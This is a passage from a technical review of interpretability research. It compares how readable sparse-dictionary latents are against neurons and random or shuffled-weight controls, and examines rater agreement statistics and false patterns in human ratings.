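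The choice of units also affected the comparison between networks. ResNet50 scored 3.6 points higher than VGG16 when participants saw latents, but the two networks did not differ significantly when participants saw neurons. The team attributes this to ResNet50 spreading its concepts over more neurons, so that a test of single neurons underestimates its interpretability. They scored each latent's direction from 0, if it draws equally on all neurons, to 1, if it matches a single neuron. The average was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16. This fits greater superposition in ResNet50, but a network can also mix concepts across neurons without superposition, as in the example of rotated directions.

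The ranking is uncertain because the study did not measure a separate baseline for each network. It is safer to conclude that rankings can depend on the choice of units than to conclude that ResNet50 is the more interpretable network.

### Ratings of a small language model

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate the interpretability of latents and neurons from Pythia-70M, a small language model, on a scale from 0 to 100. They call the raters crowdworkers, but recruited them from a Slack channel for machine learning researchers interested in AI safety. For each latent or neuron, raters saw the tokens that activated it most, the output tokens whose probabilities changed most when the researchers switched it off, and example texts with its activations shaded. Raters also wrote a description of each one.

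The researchers drew some units at random and others from circuits, the sets of units most responsible for particular behaviours. For each of two tasks, they took the 30 units with the largest estimated effect on the output. One task was to choose the right verb form after a phrase such as "The athlete that the managers like", and the other was to predict a person's profession from a short biography.

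| How the researchers chose the units | Neurons | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| at random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| largest effect on verb forms | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| largest effect on predicted profession | 36.0 | 81.5 |

Random latents scored 20 points higher than random neurons. Choosing influential units raised the average score by as much as 29 points for latents but hardly changed it for neurons. This matters because the influential units are the ones someone would read to explain a behaviour.

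The score of 81.5 is probably also high because many of the latents in the profession circuit detect gendered pronouns or names, which most people would recognise at once. Grammatical patterns are harder to spot, and Marks and colleagues noticed that raters often overlooked one, such as plural nouns, and described the topic of the examples instead, such as politics. The score of 62.3 for the verb-form latents may therefore be too low.

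### Why the gaps differ so much

In Anthropic's 2023 ratings, the median was 12 out of 14 for latents and 0 for neurons. The gaps in the image experiments are smaller partly because guessing gives 50 percent in the two-image test, which limits the differences to the upper half of the scale. Correcting for guessing with the formula from the previous section doubles the three gaps, to about 9, 18 and 9 points.

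Medians can also make a gap look larger than means would. If 55 percent of neurons scored 0 and the rest scored 10, the median would be 0 but the mean would be 4.5. The image experiments reported means.

The two-image test is also lenient towards polysemantic neurons. If a neuron responds to cat faces and cars, its nine reference images may show both, so a participant could correctly match a new picture of either. The neuron could therefore score 100 percent despite its polysemanticity, which latents are meant to correct, while scoring 0 on the Anthropic rubric.

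The range of activations matters too. The image experiments took their strongly activating references from a unit's top 150 images, out of 50,000, while the Anthropic ratings covered the whole range. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied the effect of this choice on Google's Gemma 3 4B language model, using an automated test of how easily one unit's activating examples can be told apart from another's. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder latents on the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the examples came from the whole range. The test used no human raters, but it supports the idea that showing only top examples hides much of the difference between neurons and latents.

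Differences between the networks may explain some of the remaining contrast. Anthropic's model had very few neurons, so each one may have had to represent unusually many concepts. Images may also be easier to understand than text. None of these human studies used the same task for images and text, so their results cannot separate the effect of images from the effect of the task.

### Is the comparison fair to neurons?

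A dictionary usually has many more latents than the model has neurons, so each latent can stand for something narrower. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that represent particular two-word phrases. For each of 1,500 phrases, they checked whether the best unit's strongest example contained the phrase. It did for 75.6 percent of phrases when the units were latents, but for almost none when they were neurons. The neurons of Gemma 4 26B did much better, at 20.1 percent. That model divides its neurons into many groups and uses only a few groups at a time, which allows it to have about 92,000 neurons per layer, compared with about 10,000 in Gemma 3 4B. Some of the latents' advantage may come from having more units, each of which is active less often.

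In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) made the neurons of Gemma 2 9B sparser by keeping only the strongest ones on each token and setting the others to zero. They used the test in which a language model matches highlighted tokens to an explanation, with activating examples drawn equally from each tenth of the unit's activation range. The median score was 0.59 when they kept 256 neurons per token and 0.62 when they kept 32, compared with 0.73 for a dictionary of about 16,000 latents and 0.76 for one of about 131,000. Random explanations scored 0.51. Making the neurons sparser therefore raised their score a little but left most of the gap between neurons and latents.

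Another problem is that researchers use "neuron" to mean different things. A language model has blocks called MLPs, which expand a vector into a longer hidden one, apply a function to each hidden value separately, and compress the result into an output vector. Applying the function separately gives some reason to expect concepts to line up with individual hidden values, but there is no comparable reason to expect them to line up with single positions in the output. Yet Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for a position in any of several vectors, including MLP outputs.

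Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, show how much this choice can matter. They used the verb-form tasks from the earlier study on a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. Circuits built from hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from positions in the MLP output. With a better method of estimating each neuron's effect, about 200 hidden neurons accounted for nearly all the behaviour, and neuron circuits became as small as those made of latents. This suggests that the neurons in the 0-to-100 ratings were a weak baseline. It does not show that people can read the hidden neurons, and Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

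That objection does not apply to the Anthropic ratings, which used hidden neurons. Templeton and colleagues also used hidden neurons, comparing 50 random ones with 50 random latents from Claude 3 Sonnet, and found the latents significantly more interpretable. But their latents came from the residual stream, the running total of layer outputs, so the two groups differed in location as well as type.

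The image experiments avoided this problem by matching each latent to a neuron in the same layer. The latents influenced the network's decisions at least as much as the matched neurons did, so the team did not gain clarity by choosing irrelevant directions. However, they kept the most prominent of ten latents each time, because a random choice might have picked one that captured only noise, which would have been an unfair test of the dictionary. A large SAE dictionary can also contain poor latents, and a random sample would include them. The experiments therefore show that a dictionary can often provide a latent that is clearer than a given neuron, but they don't show that a typical latent is clearer than a typical neuron.

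The matching may also have made the latents seem less interpretable than they are. For each latent, the team ranked only 2,900 images, which they had chosen by the neuron's activation. The latent's clearest examples may have been among the other 47,100.

### Studies in which neurons do well

The strongest evidence for neurons from human ratings comes from Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. One author rated 200 units from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B without knowing their source. For each unit, the author saw the ten texts that activated it most, then classed it as superficial if it responded to something like a particular word or punctuation mark, conceptual if it responded to a broader idea such as a topic, and uninterpretable if there was no clear pattern.

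| 50 units of each type | Superficial | Conceptual | Interpretable in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| neurons | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| neurons, keeping the 10 strongest per token | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| SAE latents | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| transcoder latents | 16 | 11 | 27 |

SAE latents did no better than neurons, but the samples are too small to show that the two are equal. The difference of 2 percentage points has a margin of error of about 18 points. Transcoder latents were clearly interpretable more often than ordinary neurons, although most of their lead came from superficial patterns.

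The annotator also guessed the source of each unit and was right for 86 percent of ordinary neurons, whose activations tended to be small and variable. For the other three types, accuracy was between 13 and 28 percent, where chance was 25 percent. The blinding therefore failed for ordinary neurons but worked for the sparser ones, which still did slightly better than the SAE latents.

This result conflicts less with the Anthropic ratings than it may seem to, because the annotator saw only the strongest activations, where neurons seem easiest to interpret. Keeping ten neurons per token also preserved only 16 percent of the variance in the layer's output, compared with about 70 percent for the SAE, so Ye and colleagues made neurons easier to read partly by ignoring most of what the layer does. However, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the strongest neurons, with a trained linear correction,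 preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, even though they reproduced the layer's output less accurately.

Other researchers have tried to improve the neurons or combine them. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) presents a method for finding groups of neurons that work together, and these groups matched SAEs on interpretability benchmarks. *TopK Language Models* (2025) presents models whose neurons are sparse from the start of training. It gives examples of neurons that represent a single concept, such as "work", but selected examples cannot show how common such neurons are.

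Latents and neurons are also not entirely distinct, because some latents are close copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted a transcoder latent as a copy if its input and output directions both closely matched those of one neuron. About two-thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, copies made up 6 percent of the dictionary in the smallest model and 37 percent in the largest. These copies were active much more often than other latents, so they accounted for 58 to 83 percent of all activations. Templeton and colleagues found much less overlap in Claude 3 Sonnet, where 82 percent of latents had no neuron with a correlation above 0.3. But they studied SAE latents in the residual stream and counted each latent once, regardless of how often it was active.

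In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a typical latent that copied a single neuron was active only about a third as often as that neuron. If raters found such a latent clearer, the reason could be that it leaves out some of the neuron's activations, not that training discovered a new direction. Other latents combine neurons usefully. On a prompt that asked for a translation of the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in that layer were active, while the transcoder had latents for "red" that each combined two to four neurons.

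## Are latents more interpretable than random controls?

Even when latents are clearer than neurons, much of their apparent meaning can come from the text on which researchers display them. To measure how much, a rating study needs a negative control, a set of units that should carry no learned meaning but go through the same procedure.

Even a direction picked at random has 20 strongest examples, and they often look alike. Suppose each token's activation vector x is the sum of a part e that depends only on the word and a smaller part c that depends on the context. The activation of a random direction r is then

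r · x = r · e + r · c

Some word, perhaps "papers", will happen to have the largest value of r · e. If r · c is small, the 20 strongest activations will all be on "papers", because any large sample of text contains the word many times. A rater would confidently label this direction "the word 'papers'", although nobody trained it to represent anything.

### Three kinds of control

| Control | What is random | What a tie with real latents would suggest |
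|---|---|---|
| random directions in a trained model | the direction | any direction in this model looks as meaningful |
| an untrained dictionary on a trained model | all the dictionary's weights | training the dictionary added nothing that the test can detect |
| a trained dictionary on a model with random or shuffled weights | the model | the meaning comes from the text and the dictionary training, not from what the model learned |

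An untrained dictionary is close to a set of random directions, but it also applies its activation function, which can set weak activations to zero.

A dictionary trained on a model with random weights might produce latents that are more interpretable than random directions, because dictionary training can find a separate direction for each common word, whereas a random direction mixes many words. Beating random directions therefore doesn't show that the model has learned anything. Latents can also be interpretable even if they score no better than a control. A latent that fires only on "papers" is easy to understand wherever it comes from, but we may learn nothing about the model from it.

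### Shuffled weights

Bricken and colleagues made their control by shuffling the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer model, then trained a dictionary on the shuffled model's activations. The shuffled model has the same individual weights as the original, so any difference between the two models must come from how training arranged the weights.

The human rater preferred the real latents, but the shuffled model's latents had a higher median score on the automated test, in which Claude predicted activations from a written explanation.

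The shuffled model's latents fell into two groups. Many were single-token latents, such as those for "span", "file", "nature" or the full stop. The team counted a latent as single-token if the same token had the highest activation in all 20 examples from its top interval. The real dictionary also had such latents, but the shuffled model had more of them, and they were purer. Some fired on the same token even in their weakest interval. An explanation like "the word 'nature'" makes such a latent's activations trivial to predict.

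The shuffled model's other latents fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of broad contexts such as computer code, and the researchers found no interpretations that made much sense. Claude predicted these latents about as well as it predicted polysemantic neurons, but less well than it predicted the real latents that were not single-token.

The rubric accounts for part of the human preference, because it gives up to 3 of its 14 points for promoted words that fit the interpretation. The shuffled latents got none of these points, since shuffling destroys any link between what activates a latent and what it promotes. Even a perfect single-token shuffled latent could score at most 11, below the real latents' median of 12. But the missing points do not explain why a cluster of shuffled latents scored 0, as the typical neuron did.

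Claude also judged, from the explanation alone, which words a latent promotes. Its median accuracy was 74 percent for real latents and 50 percent, the chance level, for shuffled ones. The shuffled latents had random output weights, so a chance-level result was almost inevitable. The result for real latents is more informative. Because dictionary training never uses the model's outputs, patterns in the text alone could not have produced it.

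### When simple latents win

A test that scores how well an explanation predicts activations favours latents that follow simple rules. The invented figures below show how a random model can get the higher score on such a test.

| | Real model | Shuffled model |
|---|---|---|
| single-token latents | 20% | 60% |
| score of each single-token latent | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| score of each other latent | 0.5 | 0.2 |
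| mean score | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| median score | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The shuffled model has the higher mean and median, although its latents are never better than real latents of the same kind. Researchers can avoid wrongly ranking it above the real model by comparing the two models' single-token latents separately from the rest.

The same bias could lower the score of a better dictionary. Bricken and colleagues noticed that a small dictionary may have one latent for the token "P" at the start of a word, while larger dictionaries have separate latents for "P" in different contexts. The narrower latents describe the model in more detail, but they need longer explanations, and their activations are probably harder to predict.

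### Random directions and untrained dictionaries

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, compared latents from the residual stream of small Pythia models with four alternatives: random directions, single positions in the activation vector, and directions found by two older statistical methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) picks perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose activations are as independent of one another as possible, by seeking values whose distribution departs from a bell curve.

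The team scored 150 units of each kind. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each unit from five strongly activating fragments of text, and GPT-3.5 used it to predict activations on five other strong fragments and five random ones. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

Latents scored much higher than the alternatives in the early layers. By layer 4, ICA scored about as well, and in the last layer the latents scored only slightly higher. Cunningham and colleagues could not tell whether the dictionaries or the test worked less well in late layers. Latents in those layers may represent more complex concepts, and their effect on the output may explain them better than the text that activates them, but the language model was given only the text. When the team tested predictions on random fragments alone, all scores fell, but the latents still scored higher, especially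 in early layers.

The paper lists the first five latents of one dictionary, in arbitrary order. Latents for words beginning with "w" and for the number 5 scored 0.55 and 0.57, while one for legal terms and court cases scored 0.19. Five latents are too few to prove much, but one would expect this pattern from a test that favours simple rules.

The researchers also checked whether latents outperformed random directions because they are active less often, and concluded that this did not explain the lead. The difference could make the comparison seem unfair to random directions. The researchers set only those directions' negative activations to zero, which would leave a typical one active on about half of all tokens, while a latent has a learned cutoff and is active much less often.

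Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced JumpReLU dictionaries in *Jumping Ahead*. As a control, they gave one random weights instead of training it, applied it to the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and had Google's Gemini Flash explain its latents and predict their activations. The correlations between predicted and actual activations were much weaker than for trained dictionaries, but their mean was clearly above zero.

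The score for a trained dictionary should therefore be compared with this baseline, not zero. Some of the baseline may come from the test's design, because Gemini Flash predicted activations on the same texts it had used to write the explanation. If a random direction fired on "river" and "Tuesday" in those texts, an explanation listing both words would score well even if it failed on new texts. Testing on new texts would probably lower the scores of trained latents too, but perhaps by less.

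### Transformers with random weights

The shuffled-weight result came from a one-layer model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran similar comparisons on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK dictionaries on five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before any training
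- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained word vectors left in place
- the trained model with a new random vector for every occurrence of every token, so that "papers" looks different each time

For each dictionary they sampled 100 latents. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the explanations and judged whether highlighted tokens matched them.

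In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random-weight versions overlapped. Only the version with inconsistent word vectors scored near chance. The random models' scores therefore seem to depend on each word having the same vector every time, even if that vector is random. The near-chance result also suggests that the judge could not succeed from the position of the highlights alone, as Chen's middle-token rule could, because it should then have scored well on this version too.

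The random models did worse than the trained ones at the smallest model size, and the gap narrowed as models grew. Heap and colleagues write that Bricken and colleagues found automated scores effective at separating trained from random one-layer models. But the appendix of the earlier paper reports a higher median for the shuffled model, so the two studies agree more than this account suggests.

A random network can produce such latents because it need not destroy the structure of its input. Suppose an input vector is x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and z is a list of amounts, nearly all of them zero. Multiplying x by a random matrix W gives

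Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the amounts in z are as sparse as before, so a dictionary can still find them. Real networks also apply non-linear functions. Heap and colleagues found in experiments with artificial data that small random networks could even make their inputs look sparser. They did not determine which effect matters more in a transformer.

The team then measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. If pₜ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token t in its strongest examples, the entropy is

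H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A latent that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy tended to be low in the random models. In trained models it rose from layer to layer. Some latents in the trained models had both high entropy and a high score, so a single explanation covered many different words. Those latents are the best evidence in the study that a dictionary captured something the model learned.

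One latent from a random model fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", which share a token but no concept. Llama explained the latent as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. A person would probably have noticed the repeated token at once, so human scores for random models may be higher or lower than automated scores.

The automated score was also insensitive to how accurately a dictionary reconstructs activations. On Pythia-1B, the team trained dictionaries with only twice as many latents as the activation vector has entries, and with only four active per token. These reconstructed the activations much less accurately than the standard dictionaries but had similar interpretability scores. The score did detect when dictionaries had been trained on too little text, mainly in later layers.

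Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* that this kind of highlighted-token score was unreliable for individual latents, although average scores stayed fairly stable. The overlap between average scores is therefore better supported than any claim about which particular latents score well.

Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess models in which dictionaries extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones, so they do not conclude that dictionaries miss what trained models learn. They suggest that language is different because many of its concepts are rare and already correspond to particular words, so a dictionary can find readable latents before the model has learned anything.

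### Dictionaries with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and made only part of the dictionary random. A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which decides when each latent fires, and a decoder, which holds the directions. The researchers trained three restricted versions:

- frozen decoder: the directions stay at their random starting values
- soft-frozen decoder: each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its starting value must stay at 0.8 or above
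- frozen encoder: the encoder's weights stay random, and training sets only the thresholds and the directions

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. GPT-4o-mini wrote an explanation for each of 200 latents per dictionary, then used it to sort 50 activating texts from 50 random ones. Accuracy averaged 0.90 for a fully trained dictionary and 0.88 for the soft-frozen version (the abstract gives 0.87). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a high score is not enough to show that a dictionary has learned meaningful directions.

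That conclusion holds, but partly because the test depends only on when a latent fires, not on its direction. The encoder determines when a latent fires, and in the soft-frozen version it is fully trainable. The frozen encoder is the more relevant control for this test, and it did much worse. Only about 30 percent of its latents scored above 0.7.

The soft-frozen directions are also less random than the name suggests. A direction d can satisfy the limit by taking the form

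d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where r is its random starting direction and u is any learned direction perpendicular to r. Its cosine similarity to u is then 0.6. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has almost no chance of closely matching a given true direction, which is correct, but it can still contain a large learned part.

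The random non-activating texts may also have made the test too easy to show a real difference, since scores of 0.88 and 0.90 leave little room for a better dictionary to score higher. The interpretability scores came from a single training run, but for other measures the team trained each dictionary three times. Fully trained dictionaries reconstructed activations better in all 30 comparisons and were significantly better at detecting known concepts with a single latent in 21 of 30. The paper's claim that the random baselines "match" them is therefore too strong. The researchers describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

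### Which controls have people rated?

A human rater scored latents from only one of these controls, the shuffled model. Only language models scored the random directions, the PCA and ICA directions, the untrained JumpReLU dictionary and the latents from random Pythia models. The five people who rated latents for the JumpReLU paper saw only latents from trained dictionaries.

Korznikov and colleagues themselves read the activating texts of the best-scoring latents from the frozen dictionaries, which served as controls, and found themes such as future events and deadlines. Frozen dictionaries therefore contain some latents with recognizable themes, but the best of 200 are weak evidence about the typical one. They also compared trained and untrained dictionaries on CLIP by looking at the images that activated each latent. Some trained latents in two of the four layers were clearer, but many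 in the other two were ambiguous. They knew which dictionary was which and gave no ratings.

Marks and colleagues' ratings may give a rough estimate of how people would score random directions. Their "neurons" included single positions in the residual stream, which Cunningham and colleagues found no more interpretable than random directions in their automated test. If human raters agreed with that test, they would give random directions a score close to the 32.6 out of 100 that randomly chosen neurons received. The latents' 20-point lead would then be real, but the baseline for human ratings would be well above zero.

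## Do raters agree, and do they see patterns that are not there?

People sometimes find a theme in examples that have nothing in common, so a latent can get a high interpretability rating because the rater imagined its meaning. Researchers can check for this by having a second person rate the same latent, or by showing raters examples with no common source and counting how often they report a pattern. Few studies of latents have done either.

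### How much agreement is chance?

Percent agreement is the share of latents on which two raters give the same verdict. It can be high just because both raters usually say yes. Suppose two raters each call 90 percent of latents interpretable, choosing them at random. Both say yes to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, and both say no to 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, so they agree on 82 percent.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

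κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the raters would agree if they guessed independently, each saying yes at their usual rate. The two random raters therefore get a kappa of 0. If they agreed on 90 percent of latents, kappa would be 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. Perfect agreement gives 1. If each rater had said yes to only half the latents, expected agreement would be 50 percent, and the same 90 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.8.

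Raters often accept most of the latents they see, so they can have high overall agreement but still disagree about which latents to reject. Suppose two raters each accept 90 of 100 latents and agree on 90 percent of them. Then both accept 85, both reject 5, and they split on the other 10. Each rater rejects ten latents, but the other rejects only five of those. This agreement is good enough for estimating what share of a dictionary is interpretable, since both raters accept 90 percent, but not for deciding which latents to discard.

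The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a kappa above 0.6 as generally acceptable and one above 0.8 as strong. These thresholds can be too strict when nearly all the labels are the same. In *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023), pairs of annotators agreed on an average of 95 percent of labels but had only a moderate kappa. The paper recommends also reporting percent agreement and a statistic called Gwet's AC1, which was 0.945 for its annotators.

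AC1 has the opposite weakness. For yes-or-no verdicts, it sets expected agreement at 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of yes answers. When q is 0.9, expected agreement is 0.18, so the two random raters would get an AC1 of (0.82 − 0.18)/0.82, or 0.78. A high AC1 therefore doesn't show that raters can tell good latents from bad ones.

Lopsided ratings also occur in studies of latents. In *Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), three recommendation experts rated how well explanations of 100 latents fitted the items that activated them. The average rating was 3.89 out of 4, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was only 0.34. An average that high means at least 89 percent of the ratings were 4. Combined with the kappa, this implies that any two experts gave the same rating at least about 87 percent of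 the time, so kappa was low even though the experts usually agreed. But the researchers had sampled only latents with an automated confidence score above 0.8, which probably removed most of the poor explanations, so the study is weak evidence about whether experts would recognise the same failures.

### Who rated what

Many studies cannot report agreement because only one person judged each latent. Bricken and colleagues had a single rater. The human study of Gated SAEs had five raters for one model and seven for another, but only one rater scored each latent. Comparisons between dictionaries can still be valid if every rater scores latents from each dictionary. Scores for single latents are less reliable because the rater's effect on the score can't be separated from the latent's. In the SoLU study, one annotator accepted only half as many ordinary neurons as the other two.

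In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two authors worked together to inspect 30 random latents from each dictionary. Discussion may have improved their verdicts, but there are no independent judgments to compare. They set a high bar and still expected errors, such as being overconfident about a latent that was really polysemantic or missing an abstract concept that was hard to spot in the examples.

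Other studies had several raters but did not compare them with each other. *C²R* (2026), a paper on a method for training dictionaries, had three people each make 450 predictions about when latents would activate, and compared their answers with a language model's. Paulo and Belrose did compare two human labellers, on the intruder test.

### Two researchers and 40 latents

The most detailed agreement figures for latents come from the blind check of 40 interpretations produced by Liu and colleagues' system. Two researchers with experience of sparse autoencoders rated the plausibility of each proposed connection between a latent's input and output from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as a pass. They also labelled the relation between input and output as equivalent, a shift to a different but linked concept, or a break with no established link.

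| Judgment | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| plausibility, 1 to 5 | 92.5% within one point | 0.84 (weighted) |
| pass or fail | 92.5% | 0.83 |
| type of relation | 70% | 0.58 |

Weighted kappa treats a disagreement between 4 and 5 as less serious than one between 1 and 5. The version in the table is

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between the two ratings) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

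so a value of 0.84 means that the squared differences were only 16 percent as large as chance would produce.

These figures are high partly because of the choice of latents. The researchers chose latents with low, middle and high automated scores, so both verdicts were common and the agreement expected by chance on whether a latent passed was only about 57 percent. If each annotator had passed 90 percent of the latents, the same 92.5 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.58. The annotators also judged a connection that the system had already written down, which is easier than interpreting a latent from scratch. Two people can find the same explanation plausible even if each would have come up with a different one.

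The annotators disagreed about the type of relation for 12 of the 40 latents. The published figures imply that the agreement expected by chance was about 29 percent. With three labels, it can fall below a third only if the annotators favour different labels. Based on the possible counts, it could be as low as 29 percent only if one annotator chose the same label in all 12 disagreements. The annotators therefore seem to have drawn a boundary in different places, and were not just making random errors. For example, one may have treated legal citations and "statutes" as the same concept where the other saw a shift. A clearer definition would probably help more than additional raters.

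This adds to the uncertainty about the earlier figure of 70.7 percent for latents with different input and output concepts. Liu and colleagues obtained that figure using a language model and their own review.

### A neuron with three meanings

Two raters can agree completely on a pattern that is really in the examples and still be wrong about the unit. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of Google's language model BERT. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model and recorded the vector its last layer produces to summarise each sentence. They call each of the vector's 768 positions a neuron.

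The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meanings of songs, such as Johnny Cash's "King of the Hill". Anyone who saw only these would probably have called it a song neuron. In a question-answering collection based on Wikipedia, the sentences that activated it most described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases.

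Many other neurons behaved similarly. Annotators looked at the ten sentences in a collection that most activated a neuron. Across the four collections, they found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Random directions produced the same illusion.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace it partly to the collections, which are so different that a simple classifier can usually tell from a sentence's vector which one it came from. Each collection occupies its own region of the space, and the sentences farthest along a given direction differ from region to region. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the top ten sentences may all come from one small cluster and share a topic, even if the direction as a whole is unrelated to that topic.

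A few unusual sentences made the illusion worse. In the Quora collection, the 1 percent of sentences farthest from the rest filled 48 percent of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. Removing these outliers did not eliminate the illusion, so they were not its main cause.

Some directions did have a consistent meaning. The researchers divided each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Within a single collection, 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7 percent by chance. Only 1.9 percent of pairs showed it in all four collections. That is still far more than chance would produce in all four collections at once, but most of the trends found in one collection did not hold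 in all four.

Sparse latents should be less prone to this illusion. A BERT neuron has a value for every sentence, so every collection has ten sentences that activate it most, even if the collection contains nothing the neuron specifically represents. A latent is zero on most text, so if it really represents song titles, it should activate on few or no sentences in a collection without songs. But a polysemantic latent could still appear to represent songs in one collection and dates in another.

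The obvious precaution is to draw examples from varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used the Pile, a large corpus assembled from many smaller ones, to study neurons that promote a particular next word. The neurons' strongest examples came from at least two of those smaller corpora, which makes a consistent pattern more convincing. According to the paper, the illusion could still return if a neuron reached its highest activations only in one kind of text.

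### Patterns in random sentences

Bolukbasi and colleagues also measured how often people find patterns in unrelated sentences. They mixed sets of ten randomly drawn sentences with the sets that activated neurons or random directions. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which collection it came from but not whether the sentences were random. A pattern was any property shared by at least three sentences, even similar length. The kappa values in the table were calculated by applying the Fleiss formula to the published counts.

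| Source of the ten sentences | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | Split | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| top activations of 25 neurons | 20 | 3 | 2 | 92% | 0.70 |
| top activations of 33 random directions | 27 | 0 | 6 | 82% | −0.10 |
| 29 random draws | 4 | 14 | 11 | 62% | 0.14 |

Both annotators saw a pattern in 14 percent of the random sets, and at least one did in 52 percent. Across 58 individual judgments, the annotators reported a pattern in 19, or 33 percent. With a single rater, there would have been no way to tell these patterns from real ones.

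Some of the 19 patterns were real. Ten random sentences from Wikipedia may well include several about geography, and the paper attributes some of the patterns to topics common in the collection. But such patterns give no information about a unit in the model. Patterns were stronger in top-activating sets, where they covered about 6.8 of the ten sentences on average, compared with 5.1 in random sets.

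The middle row is close to the invented example of two raters who each say yes 90 percent of the time. Annotators split less often on top-activating sentences, which the paper takes as a sign of greater agreement. For random directions, the kappa shows that this agreement came entirely from how often each annotator said yes. Whenever one annotator saw no pattern, the other saw one.

Some annotators also reported patterns much more often than others. One reported 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another reported 40 in 25 sets (a set could contain more than one). The annotators did not all judge the same sets, so differences between the sets may explain part of the gap.

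This experiment is small, and few others like it exist. None of the rating studies of latents described earlier mixed random sets of examples into the main task. The 33 percent figure does not apply directly to those studies, because their raters usually used stricter standards than "any shared property". The highlighted tokens on a latent's page could raise or lower the rate, since they give the rater less text to search but also lead the rater to expect a pattern.

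### How to catch a false explanation

A decoy unit is a page that looks like a latent's page but doesn't correspond to any latent. To make one, researchers could take one activating text from each of 20 latents and keep the highlights. Every highlight would look natural, but the texts would have nothing in common except by accident. Raters would score decoys and latents in random order, and the share of decoys they accept would estimate how often they accept a meaningless latent.

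Suppose a share t of latents are truly interpretable and raters accept all of these, along with a share f of the meaningless ones. The share they accept in total is

y = t + (1 − t)f

so t = (y − f)/(1 − f). If raters accept 60 percent of latents and 33 percent of decoys, only about 40 percent of the latents are truly interpretable. If they accept 90 percent of latents, the corrected figure is still 85 percent. False patterns therefore distort the results most for units that people seldom find interpretable, such as neurons, and could make the gap between neurons and latents look smaller than it is.

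Catch trials are items with an obvious answer, which researchers use to find raters who are not paying attention. A rater who sees patterns that are not there will still pass a catch trial with an obvious pattern, so a study also needs some items with no pattern. The 16 texts written for other latents in the sensitivity study served a similar purpose. The annotators judged none of them to be a close match, so they were not seeing a resemblance everywhere.

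In held-out prediction, raters write an explanation, then test it by predicting which new inputs activate the latent. With 20 new texts, half of them activating, a rater who saw a pattern that isn't there would get about 10 right, and would get 15 or more only 2 percent of the time. The two-image test of Borowski and colleagues is similar but doesn't use a written explanation. Asking raters how sure they are can't replace these tests, because confidence only weakly predicts accuracy.

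The new inputs also have to come from different kinds of text. Someone who thinks neuron 221 detects questions about songs would predict very well which new Quora questions activate it most strongly, and the explanation would fail only on Wikipedia or the novels.

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) showed raters an explanation of a neuron, such as "lizard", and 15 images, and asked them to mark the images that contained a lizard. Because the raters were given the explanation and did not have to find a theme in the neuron's strongest images, they had no opportunity to invent a pattern. The researchers then calculated how well the marks correlated with the neuron's activations, using images from its whole activation range.

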